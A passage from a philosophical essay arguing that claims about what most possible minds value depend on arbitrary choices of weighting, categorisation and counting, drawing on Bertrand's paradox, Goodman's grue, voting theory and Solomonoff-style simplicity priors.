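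Even when we are uncertain about something, the principle of indifference can give conflicting answers if the possibilities vary continuously. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges up to one foot long. How probable is it that the next cube has an edge of half a foot or less? If all edge lengths are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if all face areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4. Its volume is at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so if all volumes are equally probable, the answer is 1/8. Edge length, face area and volume all describe the same cubes, and treating all values as equally probable seems just as reasonable for each.

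The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a more famous example in the 1880s. He considered an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. He asked how probable it is that a randomly chosen chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose its angle at random. The chord is longer if it falls within the corner's 60°, out of 180° of possible directions, so the probability is 1/3.
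- Fix the chord's direction and choose its distance from the centre at random. The chord is longer if that distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Shackel explains the disagreement by noting that a set of chords has no natural size. Each method pairs chords with points on a line or in a disc and uses the length or area of the set of points as if it were the size of the set of chords. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and Shackel thinks that for any answer between 0 and 1, at least one of them could probably produce it.

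He does reject the third method, because all the diameters share one midpoint, so a single point represents infinitely many chords. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, avoids this objection by excluding diameters and still gets all three answers. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the puzzle as a proof that relabelling the same events can change their probabilities. This makes the result less paradoxical, but someone who wants a single answer still has to choose the labels.

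### One collection of minds, several equal weightings

Counting possible minds has the same problem, because we could count several things, such as policies or programs. Of the eight policies for dealing with strangers, 25% treat all three strangers alike. To count programs, we again use 2 bits of instructions for each constant policy and 5 for each mixed one. If every program is a string of exactly ten bits and the machine ignores any bits after the instructions, each constant policy has 2⁸ = 256 programs, because its remaining eight bits can be anything, and each mixed policy has 2⁵ = 32. The constant policies then have 512 programs in total and the mixed ones have 192, so about 73% of programs treat the strangers alike. Both counts weight every item equally. The second figure matches the earlier one for weighting by program length, because policies with shorter instructions have more ways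 to fill the leftover bits.

Counting goals equally raises the problem of the cubes. Suppose an agent gives a stranger's wellbeing *r* times as much importance as its own, where *r* is between 0 and 1. A rescue would cost the agent 2 units of wellbeing and give the stranger 5, so the agent helps if 5*r* is greater than 2, which means *r* is greater than 0.4. If all values of *r* have equal weight, 60% of agents help. But we could equally well describe the same agents by the fraction of their total concern that goes to the stranger. This fraction is *r*/(1 + *r*), which runs from 0 to 1/2, and an agent helps if its fraction is greater than 2/7. If all fractions have equal weight, only 3/7 of agents help, or about 43%. Whether most agents help therefore depends on which description we use, even though their goals and behaviour are the same under both.

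When an agent is a neural network, its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Many settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour, and some behaviours have far more settings than others, so counting every setting equally gives those behaviours more weight. If a parameter can be any number, equal weighting is impossible, because infinitely many intervals of the same length would each need the same share of the total weight, so someone has to choose a range or favour some values over others.

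A defender of equal counting could reply that "Do most programs help?" and "Do most policies help?" are different questions with different answers. The philosopher Louis Marinoff responded to Bertrand this way, separating several precise questions about chords and answering each. Van Fraassen objected that the principle of indifference was supposed to determine which quantity to treat evenly, so it fails at its purpose if we have to choose that quantity first. I think Marinoff's approach is sensible for geometry.

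 It helps less in ethics, where a person who asks whether helping is right doesn't want one answer for programs and another for policies.

### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question had a single answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973), he agrees that our intuitions about which events are equally possible are unreliable. He relies instead on the details Bertrand leaves out, which are the circle's size and position and the direction an observer is facing. Jaynes argues that if the question has one answer, it must be the same for observers who differ only in these respects.

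Let *f* be the probability density of the chord's midpoint at distance *r* from the centre of a circle of radius *R*. The argument has three steps.

1. **Direction.** Observers who face different ways have the same information, so *f* can depend only on *r*.
2. **Size.** A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses a larger one around it. If both circles must have the same distribution apart from scale, then *f*(*r*) = *qr*^(*q*−2) / (2π*R*^*q*) for some positive number *q*. Adding up the density over the inner circle gives a probability of (1/2)^*q* for a longer chord. Choosing the distance at random corresponds to *q* = 1 and choosing the midpoint to *q* = 2. Choosing the angle doesn't fit the formula for any *q*, which eliminates the answer 1/3.
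3. **Position.** A long straw can cross two overlapping circles and make a different chord in each. The probabilities agree for both circles only if *q* = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor while standing. The chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution. Jaynes argued that they should, because any other distribution would change if the circle were moved slightly, and someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce that change.

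Shackel objects that the third step answers a narrower question than Bertrand's, because it assumes that chords come from long lines that cut through many circles at once. Straws do this, but Bertrand asked only about the chords of a circle. Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries. What it means for a distribution to stay the same when the circle moves depends on how one selects the chords, and a different procedure leads to a different equation. The straws therefore don't independently confirm Jaynes's mathematics, which described straw-tossing from the start. Drory also describes his own experiment, which agrees with a symmetry argument but not with Jaynes's answer.

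### The symmetries of a possible mind

Even if Jaynes was right about straws, applying his method to minds would require knowing which changes make no difference to the question. "A possible mind" leaves almost everything open, including the mind's body, surroundings, language and goals.

Requiring that reshuffling makes no difference works for a pack of cards but not for an infinite list of minds, even without countable additivity. Jaynes gets the usual poker odds by requiring them to be the same for every initial order of the pack. But suppose we divide the list of minds into three infinite groups, A, B and C. Some reshuffling turns A into B, and another turns A into C, so all three must have the same weight. A third reshuffling turns A into A and B combined, since both are infinite and both leave out infinitely many minds. So A must weigh the same as A and B together, which is twice as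 much. This is only possible if A weighs 0, but then B and C also weigh 0, and the whole list weighs 0 instead of 1.

A more modest option is to require symmetry between goals, an idea behind some theorems about goal-directed agents. Suppose swapping "the stranger lives" with "the stranger drowns" in a mind's goals must not change that mind's weight. Then minds that want the stranger to live have the same total weight as minds that want the stranger to drown, and neither group can be a majority. Anyone who rejects this symmetry because living and drowning differ in ways that matter needs a further reason to give less weight to the many possible minds that wouldn't care about those differences.

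Jaynes admitted that his method might fail when a question leaves too much open. His example is a mixture of water and wine that is at least half wine. The probability that at least three quarters of it is wine is 1/2 if all proportions of wine are equally probable, and 1/3 if all ratios of water to wine are. Jaynes suggested that such a problem could have so many symmetries that no distribution satisfies them all. The two ways of describing an agent's concern for strangers differ in the same way, since one is a ratio and the other is a fraction of a total. An answer about merely possible minds also can't be checked against frequencies, as it could be with the straws, because no process produces such minds.

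Averaging over the weightings doesn't avoid the need to choose between them. Shackel considers this approach for chords and finds that the problem returns, because an average requires a weighting of the weightings, and there are many of those too, with no natural way to treat them equally. In a later book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, he proposes restricting the principle's domain on the basis of a more general epistemic principle.

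### A dispute about infinite ethics

The lack of a way to choose uniformly among infinitely many agents has also been a problem for a moral theory proposed in an online essay. The theory was meant to handle universes with infinitely many happy and unhappy people, where adding up everyone's wellbeing gives no useful total. Under it, you judge a universe by how satisfied you would expect to be if you knew only that you would be born into it as one of its agents.

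One commenter objected that the theory seems to require choosing an agent at random from an infinite population. Suppose a biased coin makes each person in one infinite universe happy with probability 99.9%, and each person in another unhappy with the same probability. The first universe sounds much better, but both almost certainly contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, so we could turn either into the other by moving people around.

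The author replied that a uniform choice was unnecessary, because you could start with some reasonable prior over the situations you might be in, then update it on the fact that you are in this universe. As for the biased coins, the author accepted that two universes with the same people in different arrangements can differ in value, and saw no way to avoid this without treating all such universes as equally good.

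The commenter then described a machine that makes 1 happy person, 1 unhappy person, 2 happy people, 6 unhappy people, 24 happy people, 120 unhappy people, and so on. After the 24 happy people, 79% of the population is happy. After the next 120 people, about 18% is. The swings keep getting wider, so there is no long-run share even if we keep the order fixed. The author tentatively assigned a probability of 1/2 to being happy by treating the happy and unhappy periods as equally likely, which gives a clear answer but counts kinds of period instead of people.

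The author also appealed to maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the probability distribution that assumes the least. With finitely many options and no other constraints, the rule gives them equal probabilities. The commenter pointed out that it gives no answer for an infinite list, because spreading the probability over more and more items always increases the entropy. For Bertrand's question, Shackel and Rowbottom find in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that the rule does no better than indifference and creates a new paradox about chords.

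The author's more general defence was that every moral theory needs probabilities. A utilitarian, for example, has to estimate what an action will do. That is true, but a utilitarian's probabilities are a prior, which evidence can correct. In this theory, the probabilities are weights that help determine how good a universe is, even when we know everyone in it.

Later the commenter considered a prior that favors experiences with simple descriptions, and agreed that it would produce a definite value for every universe. But suppose a universe contains one pleasant life that is easy to describe and a vast number of equally unpleasant lives that are very hard to describe. If the pleasant life has more probability than all the others combined, the theory implies that we should create this universe. The commenter thought this was obviously crazy. The weighting solves the mathematical problem by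 making some people count for much less than others, only because their lives take longer to describe.

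## How the sorting of conduct and of agents changes the majority

Even if we agreed on how to weight possible minds, the answer to what most of them do would still depend on how we sort their conduct into kinds and when we count two minds as one. An invented weighting over six kinds of fully informed agent, each with a single ultimate concern, can illustrate how much the sorting of conduct matters.

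| What the agent ultimately cares about | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reducing suffering, whoever is suffering | 12% |
| Protecting its own family or group | 20% |
| Making art | 16% |
| Making paperclips | 18% |
| Making strangers suffer | 8% |
| Only itself | 26% |

Of these agents, 74% care about something beyond themselves, but only 32% want to protect anybody else and 12% want to reduce suffering impartially. The first group is a majority only because it includes agents that want to make paperclips and agents that want strangers to suffer. Both kinds would count as moral if being moral meant caring about something beyond oneself.

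Majorities of this kind are easy to find. Of the 32 ways to sort the six kinds into two groups (counting the one that puts all six together), 31 give one group more than half of the weight. We therefore learn little from a description that covers most agents unless we had a reason to use it before counting. A narrow description that covers most agents is more informative, because any broader description that includes it must cover most agents too. If most agents reduced suffering impartially, it would follow that most care about something beyond themselves, but the reverse does not follow.

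Looking for the largest group instead of a majority makes the result even less stable, because regrouping the agents can change which group is largest without changing any agent's values or weight. In the table, the selfish agents are the largest group, with 26%. If we merge the two kinds that protect others, they lead with 32%. If we also merge the artists and the paperclip makers into "agents that make things", those lead with 34%. If we instead keep the other kinds separate and split the selfish agents evenly into those that want pleasure and those that want to survive, the agents that protect their own group lead with 20%.

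The same problem arises in voting. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer against Michelle at age 12. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

### Grue and natural properties

One response is that some categories are better than others, whatever we are counting. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how hard it is to say why. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore seem to support predicting that the emeralds we first examine after that date will be green and predicting that they will be blue.

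We can do the same with conduct. Say that an agent "helms" a stranger if it helps one born before 2100 or harms one born later, and "harps" a stranger if it does the opposite. People who had grown up with these two words would define helping as helming strangers born before 2100 and harping those born later. They could then call helping artificial because its definition mentions a date, just as we could call helming artificial.

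Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched. People have used it in many successful predictions, and nobody has used "grue" that way. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this does not solve his problem. Even if it did, it would be awkward for anyone grounding morality in possible minds in general, because a word's history is a fact about the people who used it. Minds with a different history would have different entrenched categories, and could find a different majority among the same agents.

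Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, distinguishes *natural* properties from the rest in a way that does not depend on anyone's habits. He uses "property" for any class of things, real or merely possible, however miscellaneous. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing a property doesn't make them alike. On his view, only a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Having unit electric charge is perfectly natural, being metallic is somewhat natural, and being grue is much less so.

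Lewis argues that we should accept the distinction between natural properties and others because we need it for so many purposes, though he does not claim to prove that some properties are natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* lists laws of nature, causation, events and the content of thoughts among these purposes. He also denies that our interest in properties makes them natural. If he is right, there is an objective reason to prefer "helps" to "helms", because helming is a disjunction of two very different things.

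### Whether "helps" is natural

It is much less clear that "helps" is natural enough to settle the count. Lewis doubts that there is a universal of humility (a single feature present in each case), although he agrees that "humility" picks out a property in his undemanding sense. His discussion of heat suggests why moral categories might be similar. Containing rapidly moving molecules is a fairly natural property of a hot skillet, but containing *whatever plays the role of heat* is not. Very different things could play that role, and which one does depends on more than what is happening in the skillet.

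Helping looks more like the second property. Pulling a drowning human out of a river helps because of what humans need. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that someone could design a mind that wants a particular red button to be pressed at least once. Pressing the button helps that mind if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, but it might do nothing for the mind if wellbeing consists in pleasure. The rescue and the button press share no physical feature that would make both of them help, so what unites them is a relation to the recipient's good, and philosophers disagree about what that good is.

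Sorting conduct by whether it reduces suffering does not avoid the problem. Lewis thinks creatures in pain have in common only that each is in some state that plays the role of pain, presumably not always the same one. It could be difficult even to decide which states play that role in minds built very differently from ours.

A defender can reply that a category need not be perfectly natural to be better than its rivals. Lewis makes this point about "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for small numbers but always gives 5 once a number is large enough. Neither operation is perfectly natural, but quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". I find this a convincing reason to ignore helming. It is little help in choosing between the rival categories for the six kinds of agent, "cares about something beyond itself" and "reduces suffering impartially", because neither resembles grue. The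 broader one is arguably less natural, since it means "does not care only about itself", and a sparse list of universals would leave out negations such as "not golden". But that favours the narrower one, which has 12% of the weight. "Harms" also seems about as natural as "helps", so we cannot use naturalness to decide which of them to hope for.

A moral realist could claim that goodness is one of the natural divisions in the world. That would give us a reason to sort conduct into good and bad, but we would then have found the moral facts without counting any minds.

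Behaviour alone does not fix an agent's values, which is another difficulty for claims about what most minds *value*. Suppose two possible worlds are the same in everything the agent will ever observe or do. Lewis shows that we can swap the probabilities and values we attribute to the agent for those two worlds and still explain its behaviour equally well. Everything a kind agent does therefore also fits the hypothesis that it wants horrible things to happen where it will never see them. Lewis rules out such interpretations partly by a principle of charity, which tells us to credit others with attitudes we would find reasonable in someone who had lived their life, unless something counts against it. This is sensible when we interpret other people, but if we interpreted every possible mind this way, some of the agreement we found would come from the principle itself.

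### Counting copies

How we categorize agents also affects how many we count. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could be copied quickly and cheaply, and could soon vastly outnumber humans. Suppose that out of 100 digital minds, 40 help strangers and 60 refuse. If one helper makes 21 copies of itself, helpers become the majority, with 61 of the 121 minds. It seems absurd that this could change what is right, but ignoring a copy's vote looks unfair if the copy is a new person. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

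They suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change the constitution to stop people from winning elections by making "voting-clones". Someone who made copies might, for example, have to share their one vote with them. The helper and its 21 copies would then have 1/22 of a vote each, and helping would be back at 40%. This rule removes the incentive to copy, but it also makes each copy count much less than an uncopied mind.

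If we count agent designs, exact copies make no difference, because a copy has the same design as the original, but near-copies do. Suppose three designs help and seven refuse, and the seven differ only in a serial number that never affects what they do. If we count every design separately, 70% refuse. If we treat the seven as one design, three out of four help. But the three helpers might differ only in how fast they think, and if we merge them too, one design helps and one refuses.

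Tideman's work on elections makes precise the idea that near-copies should not matter. He defines *clones* as a group of two or more candidates, though not the whole field, such that no voter ranks an outsider level with any of them or between any two of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether any given outsider wins, or whether the winner comes from the group. Choosing the candidate with the most first places fails this test, as Michelle discovered. Other rules, such as the Borda rule, fail in the opposite direction, because adding a clone can help its group win. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose three minds prefer helping strangers to ignoring them and two prefer ignoring them. Helping wins by 3 points to 2. Then add a third option, ignoring strangers politely, which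 all five minds rank just below ignoring them. Helping gets 2 points from each of its three supporters, or 6 in total. Ignoring gets 1 point from each of those three and 2 from each of the other two, or 7 in total, and wins.

Some voting rules are independent of clones, so splitting one kind of conduct into near-identical kinds need not change the result. But Tideman's clones are copies of candidates, and the digital minds are copies of voters. Another of his conditions, *homogeneity*, does apply to voters. It requires that the result stay the same when the entire electorate is repeated any number of times. Under a rule that meets this condition, copying every mind equally would not change the result, but copying only the helpers could.

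We could try to extend independence of clones to voters by dividing the weight between families of similar minds, so that a new near-copy takes its share from its own family. We would then need to know which minds belong together. Tideman can identify similar candidates from the ballots, because voters rank them next to each other. Possible minds have no outside electorate to rank them. We can easily group two minds that would always act alike, but it is less obvious whether to group two that differ in one case out of a million, particularly if that is the case we are asking about.

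### Majorities that contradict each other

Even after we settle the weighting, the categories and the treatment of copies, the majority's preferences might make no sense as a morality. The standard example is a cycle that Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three types of mind each have a third of the weight, and each type ranks three ways a society could use its spare resources.

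| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healers | Relieve suffering | Protect freedom | Pursue knowledge |
| Liberators | Protect freedom | Pursue knowledge | Relieve suffering |
| Scholars | Pursue knowledge | Relieve suffering | Protect freedom |

Healers and scholars prefer relieving suffering to protecting freedom, so two thirds of the weight favours relieving suffering. Healers and liberators prefer protecting freedom to pursuing knowledge, which is also a two-thirds majority. But liberators and scholars, again with two thirds of the weight, prefer pursuing knowledge to relieving suffering. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each type has a consistent ranking. Such a cycle can also arise without exact symmetry. Manning (2025) gives an example with nine ballots in which a majority prefers A to B, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 3.

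If an act is right only when most minds prefer it to every alternative, none of the three acts is right. We could compare two of them and then compare the winner with the third, but the result would depend on which pair we compared first. Starting with suffering and freedom leads to knowledge, and starting with freedom and knowledge leads to suffering.

Requiring a larger majority does not prevent cycles if there are enough options. With *n* options and *n* equally weighted types, we can have each type rank the options in the same circular order but start from a different one. Each option then beats the next with (*n* − 1)/*n* of the weight. With seven options, each majority in the cycle is about 86%, which is more than most people seem to mean by "most".

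Majorities can also contradict each other when no one is ranking options. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court of three judges that must find a defendant liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but not breached, another thinks it was breached but not valid, and the third thinks it was both valid and breached. One majority therefore believes that the contract was valid, another that the defendant breached it, and a third that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. It can also arise from the moral opinions of three equally weighted types of mind.

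| | Strangers matter as much as we do | If so, we should give away most of what we have | We should give away most of what we have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moderates | Yes | No | No |
| Egoists | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Every type is consistent. The egoists, for example, agree that equal concern would require great sacrifices, and see this as a good reason to reject it. But a majority accepts each of the two premises of a simple argument, and a majority also rejects its conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's cases, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the measure would work, and two think the loss would be bearable. Nobody accepts all three premises, so nobody supports the sacrifice. A morality built from principles that most minds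 accept could likewise require an act that every mind rejects.

One could let the majority decide the premises and derive the conclusion from them, or let it decide the conclusion and give up a premise. Either method restores consistency by overruling at least one majority, but the majority judgments do not determine which one to overrule. List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every combination of rational individual judgments, treat all individuals alike, decide each proposition by the same rule using only the judgments about that proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments closed under logical deduction.

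### Any pattern at all

A careful choice of weighting could produce cycles as well as avoid them, even if cycles are rare. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that any pattern of pairwise majorities can come from individuals who each have a consistent ranking without ties.

A simple construction shows how. Suppose we want helping to beat ignoring, out of three options that also include harming. We take one type of mind that ranks them as helping, ignoring, harming, and another that ranks them as harming, helping, ignoring. Both prefer helping to ignoring, but they disagree about the other two comparisons and so cancel out. We then add two more types for each of the remaining comparisons, choosing whichever winner we like. With three options, this takes six types with a sixth of the weight each, and every chosen winner gets two thirds of the weight.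 (If the construction produces the same ranking twice, that ranking simply gets both shares.)

This result applies directly to possible minds, because a weighting of them is formally equivalent to an electorate. In *Incoherent majorities*, Nehring and Pivato (2010) represent a group of voters as a probability measure that assigns each admissible set of judgments the share of voters who hold it. They also extend McGarvey's theorem from rankings to many other families of connected propositions, for which majority voting can produce any pattern of answers, including inconsistent ones.

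Someone who is free to choose the weighting can make the majority favour kindness over cruelty, cruelty over kindness, or a cycle that includes both. They could produce any consistent ranking by putting all the weight on one type of mind that holds it. McGarvey's theorem shows that they could also produce the inconsistent patterns, and that no one type needs to dominate. A majority found this way is not evidence about morality unless there is an independent reason for the weighting.

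The theorem has two limits. First, it assumes that minds with all the necessary rankings are available. If every fully informed agent preferred kindness to cruelty, no weighting could reverse that, but then we would have the unanimity that Firth and Smith wanted and would not need a majority. Second, the construction produces narrow majorities when there are many options. With ten options, there are 45 comparisons, and the winner of each gets only about 51% of the weight.

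### Restricting the minds or the claims

Majority preferences are more consistent if minds disagree in an orderly way. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, calls preferences *single-peaked* if we can put the options in an order such that everyone's preferences, drawn as a curve, change direction at most once, from up to down. Suppose minds must choose whether to give strangers nothing, a tenth of their resources or half, and each mind likes an option less the further it is from its favourite. If 30% of minds by weight favour nothing, 45% favour a tenth and 25% favour half, then a tenth beats nothing by 70% to 30% and beats half by 75% to 25%. When preferences are single-peaked, the winner is always the favourite of the median mind, the one in the middle when we line minds up by their favourites and count by weight.

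In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) describes a similar way to avoid the discursive dilemma. Suppose we can line up individuals from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of individuals is odd, the majority then agrees with the median individual on every proposition, so the majority's judgments are consistent because that individual's are. The saints, moderates and egoists cannot be lined up this way. Each type is alone in its answer to one of the questions, so each would have to stand at an end of the line, but only two of the three can.

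These restrictions make the majority coherent, but it still depends on the weighting. If the favourites in the giving example had weights of 55%, 25% and 20%, the median mind would want to give nothing. It is also unclear why possible minds should fit on a line, since they could differ in how much they care about each of strangers, animals, freedom and knowledge. According to McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, when options vary along several dimensions, majority cycles generally spread over almost the whole space, so a series of steps that each have majority support can lead from almost any option to almost any other. Idealisation could help if reflection led minds to see their disagreements as being about a single quantity, but it could just as well reveal more things to disagree about.

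A more promising reply is to claim less. Two propositions that contradict each other can't both have a majority, because two groups that each hold more than half of the weight must overlap, and a mind in the overlap would be inconsistent. Three majorities need not share any member, which makes the discursive dilemma possible. Nehring and Pivato report that majorities are guaranteed to be consistent only when every logical conflict reduces to a conflict between two propositions. Someone who claimed only that most possible minds care about something beyond themselves would be safe from contradiction, but that claim is compatible with the paperclip makers and the torturers.

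A richer morality can avoid contradiction if its majorities are large enough. Suppose *k* principles cannot all be true together. Every consistent mind rejects at least one of them, so minds with at least 1/*k* of the total weight must reject the same principle. So if each principle has more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the weight behind it, the principles are consistent. That threshold is two thirds for three principles and 90% for ten. The easiest way to get majorities as large as 90% is to word the principles so broadly that even a paperclip maximiser could accept them.

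## Weighting minds by how simple they are to describe

The agents on an infinite list can't all have equal weight, but we could give the first agent half of the total weight, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The order of the list would then largely determine the answer, so we need a reason for putting some agents before others. The best-developed proposal is to put simpler agents first. It adapts the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which measures simplicity by the length of computer programs.

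### From coin tosses to weights

Solomonoff's method needs a *universal* machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer if we put suitable instructions in front of that computer's program. The universal machine's programs are strings of bits, and some of them output a complete description of an agent. We require that no program is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where a program ends.

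Now imagine choosing the bits by tossing a fair coin. The chance of tossing a particular program is 2 to the minus its length, which is 1/8 for a program of 3 bits and 1/32 for a program of 5. An agent's weight is the chance of tossing any program that outputs it:

*P*(*a*) = the sum of 2^(−|*p*|) over every program *p* that outputs *a*

Here |*p*| is the length of *p*. An agent with one program of 3 bits, two of 5 bits and no others has a weight of 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or about 0.19. The weights of all agents add up to less than 1, because some sequences of tosses produce a program that runs forever or outputs something other than an agent. Dividing each weight by the total makes them add up to 1.

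The length of an agent's shortest program is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. An agent with complexity *K* has a weight of 2^(−*K*), give or take a constant factor, so an agent 20 bits more complex than another has roughly a millionth of its weight.

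This method works for an infinite list without any limit on length. It also prevents near-copies of a design from adding much to its total weight. Adding a ten-bit serial number to a design creates 1,024 versions, but each takes about ten more bits to describe, so together they weigh about as much as the original. New versions split the weight of their own family, and nobody has to decide which minds belong together.

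Nobody can calculate these weights in general, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) point out in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* that the usual proof also rules out computing it to within a fixed number of bits. Anyone who claims that most minds are kind under this weighting would have to argue for it indirectly.

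### Ten bits in an exponent

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose machine V can run any program written for machine U if we put an interpreter of *c* bits in front of it. Then an agent's complexity on V is at most *c* bits more than its complexity on U, and an interpreter in the other direction gives a similar limit. So an agent's complexities on two universal machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the agent is. This result is called the *invariance theorem*. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) concludes that complexity is nearly independent of the machine, because this number is small for "reasonable" machines.

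A few hundred bits hardly matter when we measure the complexity of a novel, but even 10 bits can matter when we weight minds by simplicity. Complexity appears in the exponent of a weight, so 10 bits can change the relative odds of two agents by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Suppose helpers have 90% of the weight on one machine, and another machine needs 10 more bits to describe each helper but no more to describe anyone else. The odds in favour of helpers then fall from 9:1 to 9:1,024, and their share drops below 1%. If the second machine also needs 10 fewer bits to describe each of the other agents, the odds change by a factor of about a million. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the corresponding limit for Solomonoff's priors, where a change of machine can multiply a weight by up to 4^*c*.

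Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but he suggested that reasonable candidates might differ by hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands. His student Leonid Levin replied in 1977 that when complexity appears in an exponent, a difference of only tens of bits is acceptable in practice. Ideally, he wanted a difference of only a few bits, but he thought this would require a very explicit idea of what makes a complexity measure natural.

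Actual languages seem to differ by more than Levin could tolerate. The computer scientist John Tromp used a very concise language in which a universal program fits into 425 bits. If the constant were that large, the odds could change by a factor with 128 digits. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, by rough analogy with early home computers, on which an interpreter for a language like Pascal could take up several kilobytes.

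### A machine for every dissenter

Someone who chooses the machine freely can give any agent a majority. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, describes a short construction that makes this clear. Take an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million random bits. The string's weight is almost certainly around 2^(−1,000,000). Now build a second machine that follows two rules:

- If the first bit of the input is 0, output the chosen string and stop.
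- If the first bit is 1, run the old machine on the remaining bits.

The new machine is still universal, because every old program works with a 1 in front of it. No string's complexity has increased by more than one bit. But the coin lands on 0 half the time, so the chosen string now has a weight of at least 1/2.

Suppose the string describes an agent that harms every stranger it meets. Suppose also that on the old machine, all agents had a combined weight of 0.8 before we divided by the total, and helpers had 99% of it. On the new machine, the harmful agent has a weight of at least 0.5, and all other agents together have at most 0.4. After we divide by the total, the harmful agent has about 56% of the weight and the helpers have about 44%, so this one agent now counts as most possible minds. We could have given a kind agent the same majority by choosing a string that describes it instead.

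Requiring a machine to be universal therefore restricts the weighting very little. It guarantees that every candidate gets some weight, but doesn't determine how much. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights over all the candidates.

### An intelligence test that anyone can pass

Legg and Hutter met the same difficulty when they tried to define intelligence for any agent whatsoever. They wanted to measure how well an agent does across all computable environments, and there are infinitely many of these, so they could not weight them equally. They weighted environments by simplicity instead:

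Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ) over every environment μ

Here π is the agent's policy, *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, which is at most 1. Their reason was Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

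The formula weights environments, not agents, so it isn't a measure of what most possible minds would do. But it relies on the same kind of weighting, and Hutter later helped to show how much the results depend on the choice of machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its environment by Solomonoff's method and chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward. By definition, AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the test.

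Leike and Hutter then deliberately choose a bad machine. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. They call this "hell". The machine can be chosen so that AIXI treats this environment as 100 times as probable as the normal mixture of environments. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of less than 1% of the maximum, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

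On a machine like this, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. AIXI itself can score almost as low as possible when the test uses a different machine from AIXI's. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy passes one test that uses no weights, so the test can't rank policies. A policy passes if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the point where they differ.

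### Müller's search for a natural machine

The machine that favours one chosen string looks contrived, and Müller tried to say why without relying on taste. He noticed that it can imitate the ordinary machine by reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine can imitate it only if we supply the million random bits. Perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate.

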